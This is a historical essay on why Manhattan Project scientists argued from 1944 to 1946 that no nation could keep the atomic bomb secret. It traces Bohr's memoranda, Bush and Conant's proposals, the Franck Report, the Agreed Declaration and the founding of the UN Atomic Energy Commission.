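# The atomic scientists' "no secret" argument and international control, 1944–1946

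## What a bomb required and how its control became a diplomatic question

Between 1944 and 1946, many of the scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs argued that the United States could not keep the weapon to itself for more than a few years. They concluded that American safety required international control, meaning binding regulation of atomic weapons, materials and plants by a body above national governments. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of a postwar arms race to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. Scientists in Chicago made a fuller case in the Franck Report of June 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan for control at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The American monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. No system of control had come into force by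 then. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look for lessons from the episode about artificial intelligence, but they warn that the comparison is poor in several respects, including that private firms rather than states are developing AI.

The scientists argued mainly that other countries would reach the same result through their own research. In hindsight this is easily confused with a claim about theft, because Soviet agents did steal a good deal. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling 2010), Klaus Fuchs and other agents had passed information about the American project to Soviet intelligence since the summer of 1942. The scientists' argument holds even if no spy ever succeeds, but it fails if rivals who understand the physics lack the means to build a bomb.

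### From uranium ore to fissile material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two lighter pieces and releases energy and more neutrons, usually two. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, which release still more neutrons. In a large enough lump of the right material, called a critical mass, this chain reaction grows so fast that the lump explodes. Uranium-235 and plutonium can sustain such a reaction and are called fissile materials. Neither can be mined in usable form.

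Natural uranium contains only about one part in 140 of uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which splits under fast neutrons but cannot sustain a chain reaction. The two are isotopes, atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons, and they behave too much alike in chemical reactions to be separated chemically. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, instead used the difference in their weight, which is little more than one per cent. One method pumped uranium gas through barriers full of minute holes, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly more readily. Each pass raised the proportion of uranium-235 very little, so the gas had to go through a long cascade of barriers. Another method used magnets to bend beams of uranium so that the lighter atoms landed in a separate collector.

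The second route used plutonium. Inside a nuclear reactor, neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 into this new element, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used fuel. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's centre for reactor research, showed that the first step was possible by achieving the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor was a stack of 400 tons of graphite and, as fuel, some 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and it ran at half a watt. To get plutonium in quantity, the project built production reactors, chemical separation plants and fuel factories at Hanford, in Washington State. The government paid for both routes because nobody could be sure that either would work. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, Oak Ridge and Hanford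 did not produce enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945.

All this was part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that the US Army Corps of Engineers ran from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had earlier worked on the Pentagon. Gosling estimates that the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed about 130,000 people at its peak, a workforce comparable to that of the American car industry.

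### What a rival would have needed

To build a bomb after the United States, a country needed the science, a weapon design, industrial plant with the know-how to run it, and ore. Some of these were harder to get than others, and much of the dispute over the American monopoly was about which of them would delay a rival.

The science was the least American of the four. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Bohr brought the news to American physicists in January 1939. Zaidi and Dafoe note that by the outbreak of war, scientists around the world knew that a bomb was possible in theory. Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started programmes. The German and Japanese ones did not get far, which suggests that the science alone was far from enough to build a bomb.

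The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, directed by J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. The uranium bomb was fairly simple. A gun fired one piece of uranium into another to make a critical mass. In 1944 the laboratory's scientists found that this would not work for plutonium, so they turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. They had enough doubts about implosion to insist on a test, but they sent the uranium bomb into combat untested. A rival who chose plutonium would therefore avoid having to separate isotopes but face a harder design problem.

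A plant of this kind was of little use to people who lacked the know-how to run it. Know-how is practical skill that engineers and operators pick up by doing and find hard to write down. Gosling's account describes how much of it the Americans had to acquire. Manufacturers had to produce parts that nobody had made before, to tolerances that American industry had never met. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont, which Groves wanted for the plutonium work, told him that mass production by 1945 was conceivable but unlikely. To save time, Groves's organisation went straight from laboratory research to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage, which led to repeated shutdowns and constant repairs during trial runs. This history shows how much a newcomer would have to learn, but also that a country with no previous experience had learned it in about three years, under wartime pressure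 and while pursuing several expensive methods at once.

Making a bomb started with uranium ore, although the public thought about it least. The project relied heavily on the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore typically held 65 per cent uranium, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. In 1946 experts knew of only a few deposits of comparable quality, including Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and they believed uranium was rare. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who points out that no amount of knowledge produces a bomb without uranium. This made ore attractive to anyone designing a system of control, since mines are harder to hide than knowledge. But by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be so much more plentiful than experts had believed that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

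Spies could help a rival with only some of this list. A stolen drawing might save it months of work on implosion, and its engineers might avoid a failed method by reading stolen reports. But spies could not supply ore or a workforce that knew how to keep a separation plant running.

### The Interim Committee, the bombings and the Agreed Declaration

American officials began to discuss the postwar problem before they had a bomb to test. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, convened the Interim Committee, a small group that advised on the use of the weapon and on postwar policy. Its members included James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Oppenheimer and Fermi were among its scientific advisers. Gosling reports that at the meeting of 31 May most of those present wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being,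 but conceded that the secrets could not be kept for long. Stimson's report to President Truman on 6 June already contained both halves of later American policy. He said that the members generally favoured international agreements under which all nuclear research would be made public, backed by inspections, and that without an agreement the United States should make as much fissile material as it could.

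Los Alamos detonated its plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. Eight days later, at the Allied conference in Potsdam, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin replied casually that he hoped it would serve well against Japan. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima. It killed 70,000 people at once, and the death toll had reached 140,000 by the end of the year. A plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on the 14th.

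The bomb was now public, and so was the question of what to do about it. Truman addressed it twice in October, in a message to Congress and in a speech on Navy Day, as Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, records in her chronology. On 15 November he went further. With the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, beside him at the White House, he read reporters a joint statement that became known as the Agreed Declaration. The Truman Library (1945) has the full text. It opens with three premises:

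1. Atomic weapons are means of destruction "hitherto unknown".
2. There can be no adequate military defence against them.
3. No single nation "can in fact have a monopoly" of their use.

The official case for international control rested on these three claims. The first two explain why it would be a disaster for several countries to have atomic weapons, and the third is that several countries will have them. Without the third, a government might reasonably prefer only to guard its lead.

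The first premise needs a small qualification. A firebomb raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed nearly 100,000 people, so the death toll at Hiroshima was not wholly unprecedented, but it was new for one bomb from one aircraft to cause it. The third premise was literally untrue in November 1945, when one nation did have a monopoly. It makes sense only as a forecast, and the three leaders did not say when the monopoly would end or whether it would end through rediscovery or theft.

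Their offer to other countries followed the four ingredients rather closely. They would exchange basic science with any nation that did the same, noting that the essentials were already public. They would not share detailed information about industrial plant until there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards", because peaceful industry and the bomb relied in large part on the same methods. They wanted an early survey of the world's raw materials. They never offered weapon designs. There is some tension between declaring a monopoly impossible and holding back the knowledge that sustains it, but no outright contradiction, because a government may think that secrecy will delay other countries without thinking that it will keep its own country safe.

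The leaders also acknowledged that no system of safeguards could by itself provide a guarantee against a nation "bent on aggression", and that only the prevention of war would give complete protection. For the moment, they proposed a United Nations commission to work out specific recommendations.

### Moscow and the United Nations commission

The declaration committed three governments but not the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most. Byrnes saw the next meeting of foreign ministers as the chance to approach the Soviets. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, a State Department telegram of early December, contains his draft of a press announcement that listed an exchange of views with the Soviet government on atomic energy as one purpose of the meeting. He met Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary,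 in Moscow from 16 to 26 December 1945.

Molotov accepted the idea of a commission but disputed who should direct it. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) records the argument on 23 December. Molotov wanted the UN Security Council to direct the commission, since the UN Charter made the Council responsible for peace and security. Byrnes had already agreed that the commission should report to the Council, but he feared that a commission under its direction might be unable to act without positive orders from a body made up of the same states. Bevin objected that atomic energy was also an industrial and economic matter, and proposed as a compromise that the Council could send the commission special instructions on questions of security. Molotov did not mention the veto that day. But each of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union,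 could block any substantive Council resolution, so giving the Council more control over the commission would also give each of them more power to block its work.

The ministers did not agree that day, but they had a text by the end of the conference. Washington cabled it to General MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo, and the National Diet Library holds that copy as *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945). The text was closer to Molotov's position than Bevin's first proposal had been. The Council "shall issue directions" on matters affecting security, and the commission would answer to it on those matters. Byrnes kept the provisions that reports would be public unless the Council ruled otherwise, and that approving the commission's rules was a procedural matter, which could not be vetoed.

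On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly adopted this text as its very first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*. Forty-seven of the 51 member states voted in favour and none against, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The new UN Atomic Energy Commission would consist of the states on the Security Council, together with Canada whenever Canada had no seat there. It had four tasks, which the drafters had taken almost word for word from the Agreed Declaration:

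- to extend the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends;
- to control atomic energy so far as was necessary to keep its use peaceful;
- to eliminate atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- to devise safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", that would protect states which kept the rules from those which broke them.

The commission was to proceed by stages, each meant to build the confidence needed for the next. It could recommend but not regulate, so its creation only began a negotiation over international control. The resolution also left out the three premises, so the Soviet Union had agreed to a list of tasks without endorsing the other three governments' reasons for them. The text did not settle whether eliminating weapons or establishing safeguards should come first.

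American officials did not regard all three reasons as equally secure. In March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by the State Department's advisers on international control, described the absence of a defence as accepted "without essential reservation", but called the claim about monopoly perhaps the most controversial of the three. It acknowledged strong arguments against that claim, namely that the knowledge and experience behind the American bomb were too great for independent work elsewhere to match, and that hardly any other country had the necessary industry. It replied that the basic science was worldwide, that every country was trying to raise its standard of living with the same technology, and that the incentive to build a bomb was overwhelming. These were all reasons to expect rediscovery even without espionage. The advisers and the sceptics disagreed little about the physics,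 but they differed over how soon a determined country could build the plants and learn to run them.

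## The argument before Hiroshima: Bohr, Bush and Conant, and the Franck Report

Scientists and science administrators began arguing that no nation could keep the bomb to itself about eighteen months before Truman, Attlee and King announced the idea in November 1945. They made the argument in secret papers for a handful of officials. Several of those officials accepted the forecast, but hardly anyone acted on the proposals that came with it.

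### Bohr's case for an early approach to Moscow

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project only when he reached England. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes the political passages of a memorandum dated 3 July 1944, which he had submitted to Roosevelt as the basis for a long conversation that August.

Bohr began with a technical argument. The project, though immense, had turned out smaller than one might have expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to produce fissile material and strengthen the explosion. He had told Churchill the same in May, adding in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) that the underlying principles were "common knowledge to physicists all over the world". A country that started late would therefore face a smaller task than the Americans had, even without espionage.

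Bohr argued that a lasting threat to everyone's security might outweigh any temporary advantage, however great. He did not think the customary kinds of agreement would help, because the danger was a competition prepared in secret. To prevent it, states would have to exchange information and open their industry and military preparations to one another. He acknowledged that such concessions were hardly conceivable unless every state received a guarantee of common security in return.

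Bohr wanted the Soviet government to hear of the bomb from its allies while the war was still on and before they used it. The published passages never name the Soviet Union, but he almost certainly had it in mind when he wrote that the Allies might fall out after victory over "conflicting attitudes towards social and economic problems". In 1944 the Allies still needed one another, and an offer from the side that was ahead might remove a cause of distrust before it took hold. Bohr also thought that governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. In a supplementary memorandum of March 1945, he argued more sharply against waiting. Once preparations for a race were far advanced, an offer might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

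The first conversation need not have revealed much. Bohr suggested asking each partner what its attitude would be if the prospects physicists already knew in outline came true on a scale that called for exceptional measures. Scientists who had known each other before the war could make the preliminary contact. Bohr did not propose handing over designs or production methods, although some who heard about his proposal worried that he might.

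Bohr's March memorandum proposed that everyone have full access to scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, be open to international control. J. Robert Oppenheimer, in a recollection published in The New York Review of Books, described Bohr as quite absolute on this. People would keep their privacy, but anything that might threaten the security of the world would have to be open to the world. Bohr thought such a system could work because making fissile material takes an unusual kind of effort that inspectors with a right of access could recognise, even if engineers refined the methods. He wanted a standing committee of experts, attached to an international security organisation, to follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls.

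In the published passages, Bohr did not explain how the organisation would take decisions, what it would do to a state that shut out its inspectors, or what would become of existing bombs. He left detailed proposals to scientists whom the governments would appoint. He also assumed that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had considered what refusal would mean. That is probably the weakest step in his case, because a government that ruled through secrecy might fear inspectors more than an arms race. Stimson came to a similar worry at Potsdam in July 1945, when, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he told Truman that no control organisation could function effectively if it had to rely on an autocratic state with a secret political police. Bohr conceded in 1950 that openness would demand greater changes from countries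 that had built new social systems in seclusion.

### The answer at Hyde Park

Churchill feared what he called "the threat from the east" and, as the Department of Energy recounts, hoped instead that an Anglo-American monopoly on the bomb would secure the peace as well as win the war. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, he and Roosevelt had promised that neither would pass information about the bomb to a third party without the other's consent. Roosevelt therefore needed Churchill's agreement to take up Bohr's proposal without breaking that promise.

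Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), an article in a Soviet physics journal, relates that Churchill listened with obvious irritation. Roosevelt was more encouraging on 26 August and promised to raise the matter when he next met Churchill. Bohr followed up with a letter on 7 September, which the journal reprinted. He repeated that the principles were common knowledge and added two further reasons to expect competition. Any leaked hint of American success had probably spurred other countries to greater efforts, and Germany's defeat would presumably make its atomic expertise available to all the victors equally. An occupying army can recruit the experts it finds, so gaining German expertise would require neither rediscovery nor espionage.

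Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed on a short note on 18 or 19 September (the sources differ). *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement. The two leaders would keep the matter in the utmost secrecy, and when a bomb was ready they might "perhaps, after mature consideration", use it against Japan. Anglo-American collaboration would continue after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

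Some of those involved may have misunderstood Bohr's proposal, which was for confidential consultation among allies, not public disclosure. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Bush (1944) recorded a White House discussion on 22 September with Roosevelt and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush came away believing that Bohr wanted to disclose the project at once, use it as a threat against Germany, and have Britain and the United States control the bomb and keep the peace after the war. The last point is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush's account was second-hand and he marked it as his impression, so it is weak evidence of what Roosevelt thought, but it suggests how badly Bohr's proposal was distorted as others passed it on.

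The people responsible for security did not share the leaders' alarm either. The next day, Bush (1944) reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he and General Groves saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project. They supposed he had discussed only the physics, "which is well known", with Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged his introduction to Roosevelt.

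Bohr kept trying after the war, and on visits to the United States in 1946 and 1948 he urged American statesmen to offer full mutual openness. He published the open letter on 9 June 1950, about ten months after the Soviet test had ended the American monopoly. In 1944 he had proposed openness as one part of an agreement to control the bomb, but he now wanted it to come first, because he believed the negotiations at the United Nations had failed for lack of confidence. He proposed that states have access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions in one another's countries. Governments might need to trust each other before they agreed to this, but Bohr replied that the offer would do good even if the other side refused it, since a refusal would amount to confessing that its cause could not bear exposure. He expected the offer to affect public opinion around the world, but said little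 about how that would influence a government that controlled what its citizens could read.

### Bush and Conant: publish the science, inspect the plants

Bush and Conant ran the American government's wartime research and already had access to its leaders. They reached some of Bohr's conclusions for more practical reasons. As Gosling relates, they told Stimson on 19 September 1944 that the government should prepare to release selected information about the project, since a free country could not keep the secret for long. Three days later Bush told Roosevelt that he expected the science to be published openly after the war and to advance rapidly all over the world, and that he hoped the Russians would take part. Bush and Cherwell both stressed that physicists everywhere already knew the general physics. Bush added that, because so many commercial firms were involved, it was widely known in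 the United States that the government was working on something in this field, although the military side remained well guarded.

Bush left the meeting worried. Roosevelt had evidently discussed the postwar bomb with Churchill at length without consulting his own advisers, and he had not shown them the aide-mémoire. Bush's further note, *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), describes what he told Stimson on 25 September. Bush had warned that if Britain and the United States kept the bomb to themselves and used it to control the peace of the world, Russia might make extraordinary efforts to catch up in secret, which might lead to a clash some twenty years later. Complete scientific exchange among all countries, he argued, would make a secret race much less likely. Stimson seemed largely to agree, but he doubted that anyone could hold the President's attention long enough to examine the subject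 thoroughly. He still welcomed Bush's offer to draft a statement with Conant, if only to complete the record.

Bush and Conant delivered their memorandum on 30 September. Its subjects included the limits of secrecy, the danger of a global arms race and the prospect of hydrogen bombs of enormous power (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Bush and Conant expected the Soviet Union to need only a few years to build a bomb. They proposed to publish the scientific work and hold back the manufacturing and military details. An international organisation would oversee the free exchange of scientific information and, according to the Department of Energy, would have unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world.

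Inspection is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because inspectors with free access to a separation plant would see much of what the Americans were withholding. They are compatible if the details stay secret only until inspection begins everywhere. Stimson insisted on this order in June 1945, when he told Truman that the United States should disclose no secrets until international control was in place.

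Bush and Conant differed from Bohr mainly over timing. Bush told Roosevelt that the United States should fully disclose almost all aspects at the end of the war or when it used the bomb. Bohr wanted the approach made earlier because he feared that an offer from a country with a finished weapon would sound like a threat. Bush and Conant wanted to share the science so that each country could see how the field was developing elsewhere. This could reduce the fear that a rival was secretly ahead, but it would also help a country that meant to build a bomb anyway. Presumably they thought the help would be small, since such a country could do the physics for itself.

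Bush looked for a way to try the idea on a less sensitive subject. *Biological warfare* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes Bush's suggestion that biologists of all countries fully exchange their findings, preferably through an international organisation that held epidemiology conferences in each large country in turn. Biological weapons seemed unlikely to matter in the war, so officials could discuss them fairly openly and learn something about controlling the atomic bomb while the bomb was still secret.

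Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the September memorandum to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945, but its forecast reached his successor. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman on 25 April that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose it eventually. He explained that many scientists in many countries knew parts of the discovery and its production, although few knew the whole process.

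### Three kinds of safety the Franck committee rejected

Lower-ranking scientists made the argument most fully, in the Franck Report. At the start of June 1945 the Interim Committee decided that the United States should drop the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on its Scientific Panel, briefed the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on 2 June. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the sixteen-page report. He later credited its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan to Franck and Leo Szilard, one of the first scientists to urge building a bomb.

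*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by conceding that scientists could offer no effective protection against the weapon they had made, so protection would have to come from politics. Ideally an international authority would make war impossible, but short of that, a specific agreement might still prevent a nuclear arms race. The report then considered whether the United States could be safe without such an agreement.

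The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not be enough. British scientists knew as much as the Americans about the basic science, though not about some engineering processes. French physicists would soon catch up on the science, and the whole field had begun with German discoveries. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and had enough experience to "retrace our steps" within a few years, however hard the United States tried to conceal them. Peace would make concealment harder because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and continue closely related research. The report said less about whether the Soviet Union could build the plants, though the industrial effort was what most impressed the sceptics.

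A monopoly of uranium looked no safer. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside their reach. The committee did not know what the Soviet Union had found on its own territory. It argued that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to have no large reserves, and that the United States should not stake its security on the chance that it had none. The argument rested on probability, not a geological survey, but it seems right to put the burden of proof on anyone who relied on cornering the ore, since they needed to be confident that Soviet geologists would not find large reserves.

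The Franck committee accepted that the United States could build more and better bombs than any rival if its industry worked at full capacity in peacetime, but denied that a larger stock would prevent a sudden attack. A rival that feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first, especially if it suspected American intentions. It could hide bombs in major American cities beforehand and set them off together. The committee gave little weight to deterrence because the United States would have to retaliate by air against an enemy whose people and factories might be widely spread.

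### The arithmetic of dispersal

The Franck Report estimated the danger to show what a country would have to do without international control. It supposed that in ten years a bomb might contain 20 kilograms of fissile material, of which 6 per cent would undergo fission. The bomb would explode with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. An attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could hope to devastate 500 square miles or more. If that weight refers to the fissile material alone, the 500-square-mile figure is cautious, because ten tons would fill at least 450 such bombs. These could destroy more than 1,300 square miles if every bomb worked and the areas destroyed did not overlap.

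The committee thought that an attacker in 1945 could easily pick a hundred blocks of five square miles each, 500 square miles in all, whose simultaneous destruction would stagger the nation, because the American population and industry were concentrated in a few metropolitan areas. If the government spread them out until no 500 square miles held enough to cripple the country, an attack would not be worthwhile and probably would not happen.

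The United States certainly had enough land. Franck and colleagues gave its area as about six million square miles, roughly double the true figure, which an edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), corrects to three million. The mistake hardly matters, because even three million square miles is 6,000 times the attacker's 500. The committee called the difficulty of moving the people staggering, and noted that it would be easier for countries whose governments had unlimited power over where people lived.

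Dispersal would also protect the country only while bombs were scarce. An attacker with ten times as much material could devastate 5,000 square miles, and a population spread thinly enough to be safe from the smaller attack might not be safe from the larger one. The committee's members wrote that they knew of no effective way to protect the country other than dispersal or an international agreement. Of the two, only the agreement might last, since dispersal would cause an upheaval just to buy some time.

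### Two levels of control, and how to reach them

The committee thought effective control was possible, and it offered some preliminary suggestions to the statesmen and lawyers who would have to devise it. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. Resident agents of an international Control Board would watch the mines, and each nation would receive too little uranium to separate isotopes on a large scale. That would rule out nuclear power as well as bombs, but leave enough uranium to make radioactive materials for science, medicine and industry.

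A more ambitious agreement would allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium from the mine onwards. The committee saw two difficulties. Operators would eventually use the same fissile material repeatedly to breed more from thorium, so thorium would have to be accounted for too. And a nation could lawfully build up a large stock, then quickly turn it into bombs if it broke with the agreement. In discussing the second difficulty, the committee mentioned denaturing, an idea that the planners of 1946 developed further.

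Whichever method governments chose, the committee wanted real inspection, because no nation could stake its existence on trust in another's promise. It wanted every attempt to obstruct the inspectors to count as a repudiation of the agreement, but it did not explain what the other nations should then do. Rationing ore would also face the problem that had ruled out a uranium monopoly. If the Soviet Union had deposits that nobody outside it knew about, as seemed probable, the Control Board would need to search Soviet territory for mines as well as station agents at the known ones.

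Since every great power had reason to dread nuclear war, the committee concluded that only a lack of mutual trust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. It warned that after a surprise attack on Japan, the United States would find it very hard to persuade the world to trust its proposal to abolish such weapons. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight when ordinary bombing was already reducing its cities to ashes. In the report's best-known proposal, it recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries joined in supervising it. The committee did not exclude a later attack on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

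All this assumed that control had a fair chance. The Franck Report also included advice, less often quoted, in case it did not. The committee thought even a demonstration might then be a mistake, because the arms race would begin no later than the next morning. It advised the United States to delay revealing the weapon and use the time to extend its lead. It expected a new stage of production, which would convert the more abundant forms of uranium and thorium into fissile material, to yield a really substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, other nations would have to work by guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work". But the committee warned that if Congress and the public would not pay for further work without a demonstration, waiting could leave the country worse off, since enough information might leak to start other programmes while the American one stood still.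 Secret development might also make other nations more distrustful and an eventual agreement harder to reach.

This advice shows that the scientists thought secrecy could protect the country for a few years at most, but that those years were worth having. It was also the part of their reasoning most vulnerable to espionage. They expected a Soviet bomb even if no secret ever leaked, but keeping Moscow guessing would work only if Moscow did not know about the project. Stalin already knew about it from his agents, so a delay would have gained less than the committee hoped.

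### The reply from Washington, and the censor's ink

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Historians do not know whether Stimson read it. Compton attached a note objecting that it did not consider how many lives the bomb would probably save, and that without the bomb's use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring.

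Compton's point about warning directly challenged the committee, because it implied that an attack on Japan might help bring about international control. Later events do not settle the disagreement. The Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission within five months of Hiroshima, so the bombing did not prevent negotiations, but nobody can tell how a demonstration would have changed how much each side trusted the other.

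The Scientific Panel (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) replied on 16 June that it could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. This answered only part of the report, because Franck's committee had proposed a demonstration chiefly to make an international agreement possible, while the panel judged it as a way to make Japan surrender. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, concludes that neither the panel nor the Interim Committee seriously considered the recommendations on international control.

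The panel did, however, favour telling the Allies beforehand. The Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* reports that on 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed that the attack should come without warning, but agreed that Truman should mention the new weapon at Potsdam. According to the Department of Energy, the committee also suggested that he might propose future talks to make the bomb "an aid to peace". This was the closest American policy came to the early approach Bohr had urged. At Potsdam, Truman mentioned the weapon to Stalin but said nothing about talks.

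The Franck Report stayed secret until after the war. Manhattan Project officials were angry enough about it to alter the copies in ink. Where the report called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, the censor changed "million" to "thousand". He softened a line against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone", and he blotted out a sentence in the passage on why the scientists who had started the project were reluctant to see the bomb used. The edited text also lacks the remark that peacetime secrecy would fail once the scientists had scattered, the doubt about whether the first bombs would make Japan surrender, and the forecast of a new stage of production. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the government to declassify the report. It agreed on condition that he cut certain parts, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he edited, printed the censored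 version that May.

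## What the atomic secret consisted of

After Hiroshima, many scientists put their forecast more bluntly and said that there was no secret. They were answering the popular idea that a single guarded piece of knowledge kept other countries from building the bomb. Kaiser (2007), in *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War*, counts ten answers Americans gave between 1945 and 1955 to the question of what the secret was. One answer, that there was no secret, came in the autumn of 1945, when scientists were campaigning against a bill they feared would put domestic atomic energy under military control. Another was that the only secret had been whether anyone could build a bomb, and that Hiroshima had revealed it.

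When most of these scientists said there was no secret, they meant that nobody could hand over the bomb in the way the public imagined, not that the United States had nothing to hide. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the physicist who wrote the government's first account of the project, told readers of Life magazine that there was no mysterious formula that a spy could write on a slip of paper and carry in the sole of a shoe. Attlee said in November 1945 that the ability to make a bomb "cannot be given in a formula or a handbook or a blueprint". Foreign scientists and technicians would have to visit the plants and have everything explained to them in great detail. This argument is awkward support for the "no secret" slogan, because it implies that a government could keep something from foreigners by barring them from the plants.

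Whether the slogan was true therefore depends on the kind of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Who had it at the end of 1945 | How another country could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physics of fission | Physicists in many countries | From journals and its own research |
| The fact that a bomb works | Everyone | From the news |
| Which production methods work | Anyone who had read Smyth's account | By reading it, or by trying the methods |
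| Weapon design | Los Alamos and its partners, and in part Soviet intelligence | By its own research, or from stolen documents |
| Plant know-how | Engineers and operators at the American plants and their suppliers | By building and running plants, or by hiring people who had |

### The physics, and the news from Hiroshima

The claim is strongest for the physics, which scientists around the world already knew when the war began. Many Americans came to believe that Soviet atomic work had started only after the war. *Russian Manhattan Project*, an article in Time, describes how this belief was later corrected by Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They found that Soviet physicists had contributed to the field since the 1920s and started atomic work at about the same time as the Americans. Most of their evidence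 came from Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress that few people had consulted.

Until August 1945 the most valuable thing to know may have been that a bomb would work. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of project scientists, called this the greatest secret of all in a statement that Time printed in *Heads Up*. The American government had paid for the whole project without knowing whether it would get a weapon, and another government could now spend the money with far less risk of wasting it. The Franck committee had wanted to keep other countries uncertain for much the same reason. Truman ended that uncertainty when he announced the attack on Hiroshima, and no security rule could restore it.

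### The Smyth Report

The Chicago scientists complained that the army had made a rival's task even easier by releasing an official history of the project on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth, chairman of the physics department at Princeton, wrote the history. Bush and Conant had proposed it in 1944 because they thought the public would need some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. Smyth (1945) gave the same reason in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. He did not expect the average citizen to follow how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else.

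General Groves backed the book for a nearly opposite reason, which Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, calls the military argument. Some 500,000 people had worked on the project, and many of them would want to talk about it after the war. Groves worried that if they did not know what they could say, secrecy would collapse through many small leaks. The book let them discuss whatever Smyth had included, and Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, adds that Groves wanted Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

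In the spring of 1945, Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up the first declassification rules for the bomb, which set out what the book could include. Information could go in if it was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Smyth drafted the full history and then cut it. In a recollection published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, he describes how Tolman checked the final draft against the rules paragraph by paragraph.

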